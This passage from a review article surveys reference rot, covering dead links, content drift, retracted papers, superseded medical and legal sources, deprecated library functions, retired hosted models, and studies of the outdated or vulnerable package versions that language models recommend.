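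Redirects matter more. In *Not Here, Go There*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) examined the 11 million addresses in the sample that were still redirecting and found that half led to a working page and half to an error. The errors include about 1.5 million redirects that their crawler could not follow. Some of those sampled had a faulty forwarding address, but others used an instruction inside the page that an ordinary browser would follow. If all 1.5 million worked for a reader, the share of addresses that still work would rise from 35% to about 41%.

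On the other hand, the share of pages counted as alive may be too high, because 2.5 million of the successful redirects led to a substantially different address. Some of those pages had moved with their content intact, but others had been replaced by a home page, a login page, an advertisement for the domain or, in 489 cases, the video of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". Counting all 2.5 million as lost would cut the share alive by fifteen percentage points, to about 26%.

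Counts based on status codes, including Pew's, are too low because they miss soft 404s, which are addresses that return 200 but show an error page, a substitute page or a placeholder for an expired domain. Of the cited pages in Zhang's study, 11.8% were dead by status code, and including soft 404s brought the total to 16.0%. A status check would therefore have missed about a quarter of the losses. Zhang refers to a 2004 study by Bar-Yossef and colleagues in which 29% of dead links were soft 404s, so the proportion may not have changed much.

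The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports a result close to Pew's. In a test of 88,000 outside links from *New York Times* articles published in 2013, 40% were dead. The articles came from the Wayback Machine, so the sample may not be typical even of the *Times*. For pages from 2013, though, 38% and 40% are more plausible than two-thirds, and Pew's figure is best read as a low estimate because of the soft 404s. Many dead pages survive as snapshots in web archives, but the address in a reference still fails.

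### Half-lives from the early web

The estimate that a web page lasts 44 days on average is from a 1997 article by Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) cites it alongside later, longer estimates. Wallace Koehler followed a random collection of pages, found that about 67% disappeared within four years, and put the half-life at roughly two years. Diomidis Spinellis checked the web addresses in articles from two computing magazines and found 28% unavailable after five years and 41% after seven.

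Scholarly references lasted longer than random pages. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* tested 4,387 addresses cited in a digital library journal between 1995 and 2004. About 28% failed in September 2004 and 30% the following February, and the half-life was ten years. The same paper gives half-lives of four years for references in the two computing magazines and six years for those in CiteSeer, a database of research papers.

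A half-life of four years seems inconsistent with Spinellis's percentages, since a group that has lost only 41% after seven years has not reached its half-life. The percentages probably cover references of mixed ages. These half-lives of two, four, six and ten years describe different collections from when the web was much younger, and none can safely be applied to the pages that a model cites now.

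### Testing a constant death rate

Every one of those half-lives invites the reader to assume that pages keep dying at the same rate. Pew's data make it possible to check. After about a year and a half, 15% of the 2022 pages were gone. A constant hazard that produces this loss is

h = −ln(0.85) / 1.5 ≈ 0.108 per year

which gives a half-life of 6.4 years. Ten and a half years is seven times as long as a year and a half, so the share of 2013 pages still open should be 0.85⁷, or about 0.32. The prediction is that 68% of them would be gone. The measured figure is 38%.

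The table shows the same calculation for all eleven years. Its last column uses a second model, in which 60% of pages never disappear and the other 40% disappear at a constant rate, again set to match the 15%.

| Crawl | Years until the test | Gone, measured | Average hazard per year | Gone, if constant rate | Gone, if 60% never die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.17 | 5% | 6% |
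| 2022 | 1.5 | 15% | 0.11 | 15% | 15% |
| 2021 | 2.5 | 22% | 0.10 | 24% | 22% |
| 2020 | 3.5 | 27% | 0.09 | 32% | 27% |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 32% | 0.09 | 39% | 30% |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 31% | 0.07 | 45% | 33% |
| 2017 | 6.5 | 26% | 0.05 | 51% | 35% |
| 2016 | 7.5 | 30% | 0.05 | 56% | 36% |
| 2015 | 8.5 | 31% | 0.04 | 60% | 37% |
| 2014 | 9.5 | 35% | 0.05 | 64% | 38% |
| 2013 | 10.5 | 38% | 0.05 | 68% | 39% |

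The constant rate fits tolerably for the first three or four years and then fits badly. The average hazard drops from about 0.17 a year to about 0.05. Pages seem most likely to disappear soon after a crawler finds them, and those that survive the first few years are fairly safe.

A constant rate of loss still predicts too many missing pages after allowing for uncertainty about the crawl months. Even the dates most favorable to it, January for the 2022 crawl and December for the 2013 crawl, give a predicted loss of 59%. The prediction is also too high if the 8% loss in the first half-year is mostly temporary server trouble, which would make young pages look more fragile than they are. Measuring from the end of that half-year, and using only the rise in losses from 8% to 15%, gives a predicted loss of 58%.

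For 68% of the 2013 pages to be gone, nearly half of those that Pew counted as accessible would have to be soft 404s, pages that still load although their original content is no longer there. In Zhang's sample of cited sources, error pages, substitutes and placeholders made up about 8% of the responses with HTTP status 200.

The eleven groups contain different pages, so Pew's chart alone cannot show that loss slows as pages age. Pages from 2022 may disappear quickly and pages from 2013 may always have disappeared slowly, each at its own constant rate. The bump around 2018 and 2019 shows that the groups do differ. Studies that followed one group over time give better evidence. Koehler's collection stopped shrinking after four years of heavy losses and reached what he called a steady state. At a constant rate with a two-year half-life, it would have lost three-quarters of the remaining pages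 in the next four years.

The tweets Pew studied also disappeared fastest soon after they were posted. Pew collected each tweet as it appeared, and about 3% had gone within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. The loss was therefore 3% on the first day, a little over 1% a day for the rest of the week, and about 0.2% a day for the rest of the month. Tweets are not web pages, though, and some disappeared only because their owners made their accounts private.

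### Why the death rate falls

The rate at which a group of pages disappears can fall over time even if no single page's risk changes. A group may contain some pages that are likely to go soon, such as job advertisements and product listings, and others that somebody intends to keep. The first kind disappears early, so after a few years most of the remaining pages are of the second kind and the group's overall rate of loss is low. A mixture like this, shown in the last column of the table, fits Pew's figures fairly closely, missing mainly the low years around 2017. The 60% share of permanent pages in the mixture was chosen to fit the data, not measured.

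*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compared 15 crawls of German university websites, made between 2013 and 2021, and fitted a single survival rate of 0.73 a year. That gives a half-life of about 2.2 years, close to Koehler's.

A later paper from the Common Crawl Foundation found the single rate inadequate. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, estimated the survival rate in two ways. One used the overlap between pairs of crawls, and the other used how fast the total number of different addresses or domains grows as more crawls come in. If all pages died at one rate, the two estimates would agree, and for both Common Crawl and the German university sites they did not. The researchers then split the population into a core that never dies and a remainder, or shell, that turns over at a steady rate. The overlap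 between two crawls t rounds apart becomes

overlap = κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ

where κ is the core's share of the population, α is the share of the shell that survives each round, and c is the share of the shell that each crawl captures. With this version, both methods gave a core of about 40% for the domains in Common Crawl. For individual addresses on the German university sites the core was only about 6%. Some disagreement remained for Common Crawl, which Paris and colleagues take as a sign that the shell is itself a mixture.

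α is the survival rate that the crawler sees, so a page that still exists counts as gone if the crawler stops visiting it. Assuming that core pages never disappear is also a simplification. But a single survival rate did not fit either archive, even though their crawlers have very different designs.

Statisticians often describe a falling hazard with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^k), in which τ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls with age if k is below 1. A Weibull curve through Pew's 15% and 38% has a k of about 0.55 and predicts a loss of about 8% after half a year, which is what Pew measured. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) fitted such curves to how long pieces of Wikipedia content last before an editor replaces them. For the six kinds of content that changed at all, k ranged from 0.17 to 0.35. Because these fits measure editing, they are only indirect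 evidence about pages going offline. A log-normal curve, whose hazard also falls at later ages, fitted all six kinds better, so the exact formula is less certain than the fall in hazard with age.

The hazard does not fall to zero, however. According to the Internet Archive's summary, Jonathan Zittrain's team at Harvard checked about two million outside links in the *New York Times* for a 2021 article. A quarter of the links to specific pages no longer worked, including 72% of those from 1998. The 1998 figure implies an average hazard of about 0.055 a year over 23 years, slightly above the level at which Pew's older pages settle.

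## Sources that still open but have changed or been withdrawn

A working link can still be a wrong reference, because since somebody cited it, the site's owner may have changed the page, a journal may have withdrawn the paper, or a legislature may have replaced the law.

A 2008 article about a congressional race linked to the official page of a New York City Council member. The link still works, but it now leads to the page of the district's current member. Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain, of the Harvard team that checked the *New York Times* links, give this example in *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (*Columbia Journalism Review*). A link that a model cites from memory can likewise open a page that has changed since the model was trained.

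### Comparing a page with its snapshot

In *Scholarly Context Not Found*, Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) introduced the term reference rot to cover both link rot and content drift. They collected about 1.8 million scientific and medical articles published between 1997 and 2012. About 393,000 of these contained a total of 1,059,742 links to things other than journal papers, such as project sites, software and blogs. They checked whether each link still worked and whether any of six web archives held a snapshot from within 14 days of the article's publication.

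"Scholarly Context Not Found" (Klein et al., 2014) estimated that one in five scientific articles suffers from reference rot, and seven in ten of those that link to web sources other than scholarly papers. These figures count articles rather than links, and they show only that readers could no longer see the web sources as they had been, because the researchers did not compare any texts.

Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, compared the cited versions of pages with the live ones, starting from the same million links. Nobody had recorded what each page looked like when it was cited, so the researchers searched 19 archives for the last snapshot before the article's publication and the first one after it. If the two matched, the page had probably looked the same in between, and they could compare the snapshot with the live page.

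They used four measures of similarity, each scaled from 0 to 100. Simhash compares short fingerprints of the two texts and reacts to small edits. Cosine similarity compares the distinctive words. The other two, Jaccard and Sørensen-Dice, compare sets of items A and B:

Jaccard = 100 × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Sørensen-Dice = 100 × 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here the items are the unique characters in each text. "Birds eat cats" has ten, counting the space, and "birds eat cake" has the same ten plus a k. The Jaccard score is 10/11, or 90.9, and the Sørensen-Dice score is 20/21, or 95.2. Cosine similarity is only 50.3, because a distinctive word has changed.

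Two snapshots matched only if they scored 100 on all four measures. Jones and colleagues tested this rule on 120,734 pairs of snapshots that web servers had marked as unmodified, and 98.9% of the pairs scored 100 on all four.

About 30% of the million links had matching snapshots. When the researchers visited those pages in August 2015, 21.4% no longer returned any content. They could compare the text of 241,091 of the others, and 76.35% had changed. In total, 81.5% of the links with matching snapshots were either dead or led to changed text, a problem known as reference rot. About a quarter of the links from 2012 articles still led to an unchanged page after roughly three years, compared with a tenth or fewer of the links from 2003 to 2005.

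The true share of changed pages may be higher, because the method leaves out every page that changed between the two snapshots and so overrepresents stable pages.

Other studies give lower figures. According to *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Massicotte and Botter found drift in about 50% of the web references in doctoral theses. Jones and colleagues report that Andrew Jackson compared pages in the UK Web Archive with their live versions and found about 40% gone after two years and 40% unrecognisable, with 60% affected in all. These figures are roughly consistent if the second 40% refers to the pages still online. Jones and colleagues dropped Jackson's similarity measure because it was unreliable for short texts.

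Jones and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of US Supreme Court opinions as finding drift in around 50% of links. The CJR article, which shares some authors with that study, reports that nearly half of the links had changed or were gone, so the figure for drift alone must be lower.

### Changes that do no harm

A strict threshold counts a new copyright year at the foot of a page as drift. Layouts, menus and advertisements also change often. In a study that Jones and colleagues review, a median of 63% of the elements in a page's code survived five weeks and only 11% survived a year. A page's subject seems to last longer. Klein, Shipman and Nelson (2010) found in *Is This a Good Title?* that page titles were far more stable than page text. But the subject can change too. By 2009, the site of a 2006 conference on hypertext held unrelated material, probably because the organisers had let the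 domain lapse.

Jones and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that drift may matter less when an author cites a whole project rather than a particular statement. About a third of the links they studied pointed to home pages, most often that of the programming language R, with 6,697 links. Someone who cites R in this way probably wants readers to see the current site.

Under a more lenient rule, a page counted as similar enough if its average score was above 80. About 60% to 70% of links from 2012 passed, depending on where the articles came from, compared with about 40% to 60% of links from 2009.

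This average is a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. "Birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" average 91.8, high enough to count as the same text, although they describe opposite events. Any two long pages in English use nearly the same characters, so one of the two scores in the average will be close to 100 whatever the pages are about.

The Harvard team had people check 4,500 randomly chosen *Times* links that still worked, and 13% led to pages that no longer had the information the article had referred to. The share was 4% for links from 2019 and 25% for links from 2009.

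Zhang did a similar test on links that AI systems had cited, using ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers whose claims experts checked in 2023. In October 2026, Zhang requested the sources of 6,156 claims again. A language model compared each claim with the passage saved in 2023 and with the best-matching part of the live page. Of the 981 claims that the saved passage supported and whose page still loaded properly, only 5.8% were no longer supported by the live page.

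When Zhang counted every page that returned HTTP status 200 as working, the figure rose to 21.9%. Most of the extra cases were not changes to the cited text. Of 274 apparent drifts, 96 were error pages, substitute pages or placeholders for expired domains, 73 were captchas or block notices, and 48 were empty or incomplete pages. Jones and colleagues compared whatever text the server returned, so their 76% probably includes some error pages too.

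### Shares after one, three and five years

The two tests of whether the cited information is still there give fairly similar rates of loss. If the Harvard reviewers did their work in about 2020, the links from 2009 were then roughly eleven years old, so a loss of 25% works out to about 2.6% a year. Zhang's 5.8% over three years works out to about 2% a year. The bottom row of the table assumes that such a rate stays constant.

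The figures in the other two rows are rougher because they rest on the assumption that 10% to 20% of links were dead after three years and 20% to 30% after six. The assumption is needed because Jones and colleagues include dead links in their yearly percentages.

| What counts as changed, among links that still open | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in the text (Jones and colleagues) | No figure | About 70% | 70–80% |
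| Average similarity of 80 or less (Jones and colleagues) | No figure | 10–35% | 15–50% (after 6 years) |
| Cited information no longer there (CJR, Zhang) | 2–3% | 6–8% | 10–13% |

The bottom row matters most to a user checking a model's claim. It suggests that drift spoils far fewer references than the well-known "three out of four" figure implies, though its estimate may be too low for some sources. Zhang's program could read the live page for only 40.5% of the claims, and the loss of support ranged from 3.8% to 10.3% across the four answer systems.

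Neither test separates a lost source from a corrected one, such as the SciPy 1.12.0 release notes.

The tests also miss pages that still support the claim but are out of date. As Jones and colleagues point out, a changed page gives the reader no warning, whereas a dead link produces an error message.

### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when somebody finds serious problems in it after publication. The paper usually stays online, often with "RETRACTED" added to the title, but a model may have learned from a copy made before the retraction, which has no such label.

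Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Thelwall chose articles that had attracted a lot of attention on social media, to give the models the best chance of having read about the retractions. GPT-OSS-120B described 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%.

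All the retractions were issued before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' stated cutoffs. For GPT-OSS-120B, the margin is smaller than its stated cutoff suggests, because tests by Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of the news dropped sharply from September 2023.

The models often replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, so they may have been searching that text instead of their memory. They did remember some cases, since all three recognised the same 14 articles, when independent guesses would have produced less than one match. But the reasons they gave were often wrong. Gemma blamed one retraction on fabricated data, while the journal's notice cited doubts about the origin of the materials and the experimental methods.

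False alarms were rare. In a test on valid articles from eight journals, Thelwall counted 55 wrong claims of retraction in about 49,000 answers.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with very many retractions, as well as papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, which suggests that they judged papers partly by the author's reputation.

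In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful studies, 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

To test whether models would cite retracted papers, Yao, Gu and colleagues (*AI misuse of retracted literature*, 2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that...?"

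- **ChatGPT-4o** based 74 answers on retracted papers and gave no warning in more than a third of them.
- **Grok 3** did so in 69 answers, and more than half had no warning.
- **DeepSeek-V3** used only one retracted paper. This was hardly caution, since it made up references in 82 of the 93 answers.

Current search tools make the same mistake. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They used 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. They first asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic and for relevant articles, then asked for a summary of the paper and whether and why it had been retracted.

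Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in its overviews for 2 of the 15 topics, ChatGPT 5 for 3 and SciSpace for 8. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. The three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper.

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools rely on databases that are seldom updated. The grading was also strict, so an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong.

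All of these tests start from papers that the researchers already knew to be retracted or doubtful, so they do not show how often a model cites one in ordinary use. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for this:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

Few papers are retracted overall, so a system that cites widely will score close to 1. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), the score becomes informative on contested or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

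### Replaced medical guidance

Medical advice can change even when nobody has made a mistake. Cochrane, which reviews the evidence on medical questions, updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. In 2011 its reviewers said there was too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. Both reviews are real sources, but a model that cites the first gives the user outdated advice.

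Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, a third. The researchers asked eight models to label each of the 512 questions as supported, refuted or not enough information. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of cases.

A model that guessed at random among three options would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so only the part of these percentages above a third, at most about seven percentage points, suggests outdated knowledge in particular. The models did nearly as badly on the current verdicts.

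The full set of 16,501 questions gives better evidence that the models rely on older knowledge. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, even though the models' cutoffs were in 2023. Vladika and colleagues also searched OLMo 2's public training data for the titles of the reviews and found that older reviews generally appeared more often. Like the old copies of Wikipedia articles, these reviews had more time to spread across the web.

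*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports a smaller test on hepatitis B, for which the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guidelines in 2024. Researchers wrote five patient cases for which the two versions recommend different treatment, and gave them to GPT-4 a few days after the new version came out. Seven physicians rated the answers. GPT-4's advice matched the new guidelines 51% of the time without the new text and 91% of the time with it. Five cases are too few for a precise rate, but the model is very unlikely to have been trained on guidelines that were only days old.

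### Revised standards and amended laws

Some standards change while their web address stays the same. In September 2024, Jeremy Howard published a proposal for llms.txt, a file that website owners can use to point language models to useful pages. He released version 2 on August 10, 2026. A model with an earlier training cutoff could give the right address but describe the old version.

It is harder to tell whether a law is still in force, because a later act can displace an earlier one without naming it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, includes cases in which a new instrument changes a threshold or tax bracket and so repeals the old rule by implication. The old text does not show the change. Other questions concern temporary laws that legislators have extended. A model that relied on the original expiry date would reject a source that is still valid.

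*NitiBench+* (2026), a set of test questions about Thai law, sorts the laws that courts cited into unchanged, amended and repealed. It compares the section in force on the date of the court's decision with the one in force on September 1, 2026. It counts any difference in the text as an amendment, so it cannot tell a new rule from a change of wording either.

An older version of a source is sometimes the right one to cite. Courts apply the law that was in force when the facts occurred, and the Thai Penal Code sets this rule for criminal matters. Someone asking about a 2019 offence would generally need the 2019 text, even if the link to today's version works.

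## Out-of-date packages, versions and API calls

The right reference for a library call such as `scipy.histogram` depends on which version the user has installed. A model can go wrong by naming a function that this version has removed or does not have yet.

### How software references go stale

A breaking change is a change to a package that makes existing code fail. Many maintainers use semantic versioning to warn users of such changes. In a version number such as 1.12.0, they should raise the first (major) part when a change breaks existing code, the second (minor) for a compatible addition and the third (patch) for a fix. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that maintainers frequently violate this convention, so a minor or patch upgrade may still make existing code fail.

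Maintainers often deprecate a function before removing it. The maintainers of PyTorch, a machine learning package, have deprecated `torch.svd` in favour of `torch.linalg.svd` and plan to remove the older function. In other cases the function stays but its inputs change. The `violinplot` function in Seaborn, a plotting package, used to take an input named `bw`, which `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` have replaced. When Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked GPT-4o mini for code that would work with Seaborn 0.13.0, it still used `bw`. A function can also keep its name and inputs but return a different result, which is the hardest change to notice because the code still runs.

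A version can also become a bad recommendation when somebody finds a security flaw in it, even though its code has not changed. Publicly recorded flaws get an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Version 41.0.3 of the Python package `cryptography`, for example, still installs without an error but has seven known CVEs.

### How often releases break existing code

The best long-run figures come from Java. *Breaking Bad?*, a 2021 study of the Java package archive Maven Central, found breaking changes in 20.1% of minor and patch releases, which should have had none. The share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Only 7.9% of the projects that used these packages were affected, mostly because the rest did not call the functions that had changed. On npm, the main archive for JavaScript, *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) found that 11.7% of client packages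 were affected.

When a model refers to a function, the chance that this particular function has changed matters more than the chance that something in its package has. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracked every public function of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy over the nine or ten most widely used versions of each. Between 33% and 71% of the functions appeared, disappeared or changed their inputs across those versions.

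That range overstates the risk to a typical user because it includes new functions and gives obscure functions the same weight as popular ones. Cipollone and colleagues also collected calls from projects on GitHub, and only 15% to 18% of the functions in that sample had changed. Models learn mostly from popular calls, which are more stable.

The programming language Rust has a new release about every six weeks. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted at least 495 changes to its functions over 15 releases between July 2023 and February 2025, or about 33 per release.

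### From deprecation to removal

Many deprecation notices give users no time to switch. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, followed 830 deprecated functions, classes and methods from 33 popular Python packages. They wrote a working call for each one and ran it on successive releases up to August 2025. By the release that announced the replacement, 31.4% of the old calls had stopped working.

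Some users may have had more warning than this suggests, because He and Xiao date the announcement to the first release notes that name both the old function and its replacement. Earlier notes may have mentioned only the deprecation. He and Xiao also left out functions that maintainers dropped without naming a replacement, and users of those functions may have had less warning.

Most deprecated calls eventually fail. Going by He and Xiao's figures, at least 73% of the 830 had stopped working by August 2025. The time this takes varies too much for a typical interval to be useful. `scipy.histogram` kept working for eight minor releases, counting the one that deprecated it. In Gensim, a package for analysing text, one old call failed in version 1.0.0, but its definition stayed in the source code until 4.0.0, so someone who looked it up there would have thought it still worked.

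Replacing a function's name does not always repair a call. Of the replacement functions that He and Xiao could compare with the originals, 41.0% took different inputs.

### Hosted models that shut down

A programmer can keep using an old package for years, but requests to an online service fail once the provider shuts it down. AI models offered through APIs have especially short lives. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put the life of a hosted model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

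OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026.

Kim searched GitHub for code changes in which a project moved off a retired model, and compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown, and the median change came 39 days after it. These are some of the results for individual models and services:

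| Model or service | Days of notice | Shutdown | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | April 2026 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | June 2026 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | October 2025 | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | March 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | December 2024 | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | August 2026 | 14% |

Longer notice seems to help, though the vision preview is a clear exception. The Assistants API figure is probably too low, because Kim collected the data in September 2026, about a month after that shutdown. In the study as a whole, only 27% of late fixes arrived within a month. At that pace, the Assistants API figure would eventually exceed a third.

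A late change does not always mean that an application was broken in the meantime. Two people checked a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. Some failures were silent. One application that identified dog breeds hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

In 94% of the projects, programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code. Code like this ends up in training data, and a language model that learned from it will keep suggesting models that have since been shut down.

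### PinTrace and the age of recommended versions

Programmers often pin a package, which means they record the exact version to install. When a language model writes the code, it may choose that version. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested these choices in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* using PinTrace, a benchmark of 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The questions date from 2020 to 2025 and involve 267 packages.

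Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the questions in two tests. In the inline test, the model had to write a version number in a comment beside each package it imported. In the manifest test, it had to write a separate list of packages to install, as is usual in larger projects.

How often models gave a version depended heavily on the format. GPT-5.4 gave one for 95.18% of its package references in the inline test and 6.45% in the manifest test. Across all ten models, the share ranged from 26.83% to 95.18% in the inline test and from 6.45% to 59.19% in the manifest test. When a package list gives no version, the installer normally fetches the newest one, so a model that omits the version avoids recommending an old release.

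About 11% of the inline references did not match any published release. Most of these gave plausible version numbers that did not exist, such as `opencv-python` 4.8.0, where the real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. Models also invent package names, which is a security risk because an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it.

Among the recommended versions that did exist, Wang and colleagues found that the median release date was 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff, depending on the model. The table covers the five models for which they report enough detail, and its last column gives the age of the same versions at the model's release.

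| Model | Cutoff used | Median version dates from | Lag behind cutoff | Age when the model came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | About April 2024 | 16 months | 23 months |
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 (model's own answer) | July 2023 | 9 months | 30 months |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 (model's own answer) | June 2023 | 31 months | 32 months |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 (model's own answer) | March 2023 | 21 months | 28 months |
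| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 (model's own answer) | May 2023 | 19 months | 26 months |

Wang and colleagues got the cutoffs behind both ends of the 9-to-31-month range by asking the models, which is unreliable. Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B recommended versions of almost the same age, and their lags differ mainly because they gave very different cutoffs. In Li and colleagues' finance test, Qwen3.5-397B's knowledge ended in April 2025, and measuring from that date would reduce its lag to 22 months. GPT-5.4's 16 months is the most reliable figure in the table because its cutoff comes from the developer.

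Even GPT-5.4's median version was nearly two years old when the model came out, and it would be about 32 months old in December 2026.

### Why models prefer old versions

Models tend to choose the same few versions. Of the recommendations for `requests`, a package for fetching web pages, 75% were for version 2.31.0, although the package has more than 50 published versions. For NumPy, 43% were for version 1.24.3.

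Wang and colleagues think the cause is the training text, where documentation and package lists mention old versions far more often than recent ones, much as old copies of Wikipedia articles outnumbered the 2023 copy in RedPajama's data. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 package lists on GitHub and found that a large share of the pinned versions were well behind the latest release. Programmers often keep old versions deliberately, to avoid breaking a working project, so models may be copying choices that made sense in their original setting.

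The questions may also have contributed. About three-quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022, and a question about an old problem may lead a model to an old version. The study does not separate this effect from the influence of the training text.

### Versions with known security flaws

In the inline test, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks, depending on the model, included at least one package version with a known CVE. Of the vulnerable versions, 62.75% to 74.51% had a flaw rated high or critical. Only 63 of the 1,289 different vulnerable versions had a release in the same major series without a known flaw, so switching to a newer release in that series would seldom have solved the problem.

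These shares depend partly on the method. When a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues filled in the latest release as of February 2026, which could also have a known flaw. The most common vulnerable version in the study was Django 6.0.1, a January 2026 release of a package for building websites. It appears 400 times across all ten models, and the researchers must have filled in most of these, since that version came out after nearly all of the models' cutoffs.

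GPT-5.4 hardly ever named a version in the manifest test, yet 28.1% of its tasks still included a known flaw, compared with 46.2% in the inline test. The old versions it named therefore seem to account for roughly 18 percentage points of the inline figure. Wang and colleagues used only packages with at least one recorded flaw, and a CVE does not mean an attacker could exploit it in that particular program.

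Between 72% and 91% of the distinct flaws found in each model's recommended versions were public before that model's cutoff, so the model could in principle have learned about them. But, as with `scipy.histogram`, a later notice does not remove the old recommendations from the training data.

### Why most of the code did not run

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the recommended versions worked. They ran the models' code on Python 3.12 for 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems that come with tests. In the inline test, GPT-5.4 passed 48.62% of the tasks. The other nine models each passed less than 20%, and the lowest passed 6.49%.

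Most of the failures occurred before any test could run, because the packages would not install. Some versions conflicted with each other, and others needed `distutils`, a module removed in Python 3.12. The recommended versions had been reasonable choices for the Python of a few years earlier. With the same recommendations, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 38.25% of the tasks on Python 3.10 and only 16.73% on 3.12.

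To check whether the versions were at fault, the researchers kept the code unchanged in PinTrace tasks that had failed to install and tried versions up to three releases earlier or later. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model.

Old versions explain only some of the failures. In the manifest test, where most packages were at their latest release, the best model passed only 51.38% of the tasks, and many of the remaining failures came from mistakes in the code itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 48.76% in the manifest test and 7.32% in the inline test. This difference of about 41 percentage points seems to come from its choice of versions, though part of it comes from malformed code the model wrote when it had to add version comments.

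### Warnings in the prompt and versions from outside

Wang and colleagues tried two simple remedies in the inline test. In one, they told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs. In the other, they looked up a version of each package and put it in the prompt, choosing the newest release without a known flaw or, if there was none, the one with the fewest known flaws.

| Model | Tasks with a known flaw: no help | With warning | With versions supplied | Tests passed: no help | With warning | With versions supplied |
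|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 7.3% | 23.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 18.2% | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 41.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% | 9.8% | 20.6% | 46.8% |

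The warning barely improved security, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. To follow it, a model would have to recall which flaws affect which versions, because it cannot check a database while it writes. Supplying the versions worked much better because the researchers had already done that check. Some risk remained, since every release of about 9% of the packages had a known flaw and the models sometimes added packages not on the list.

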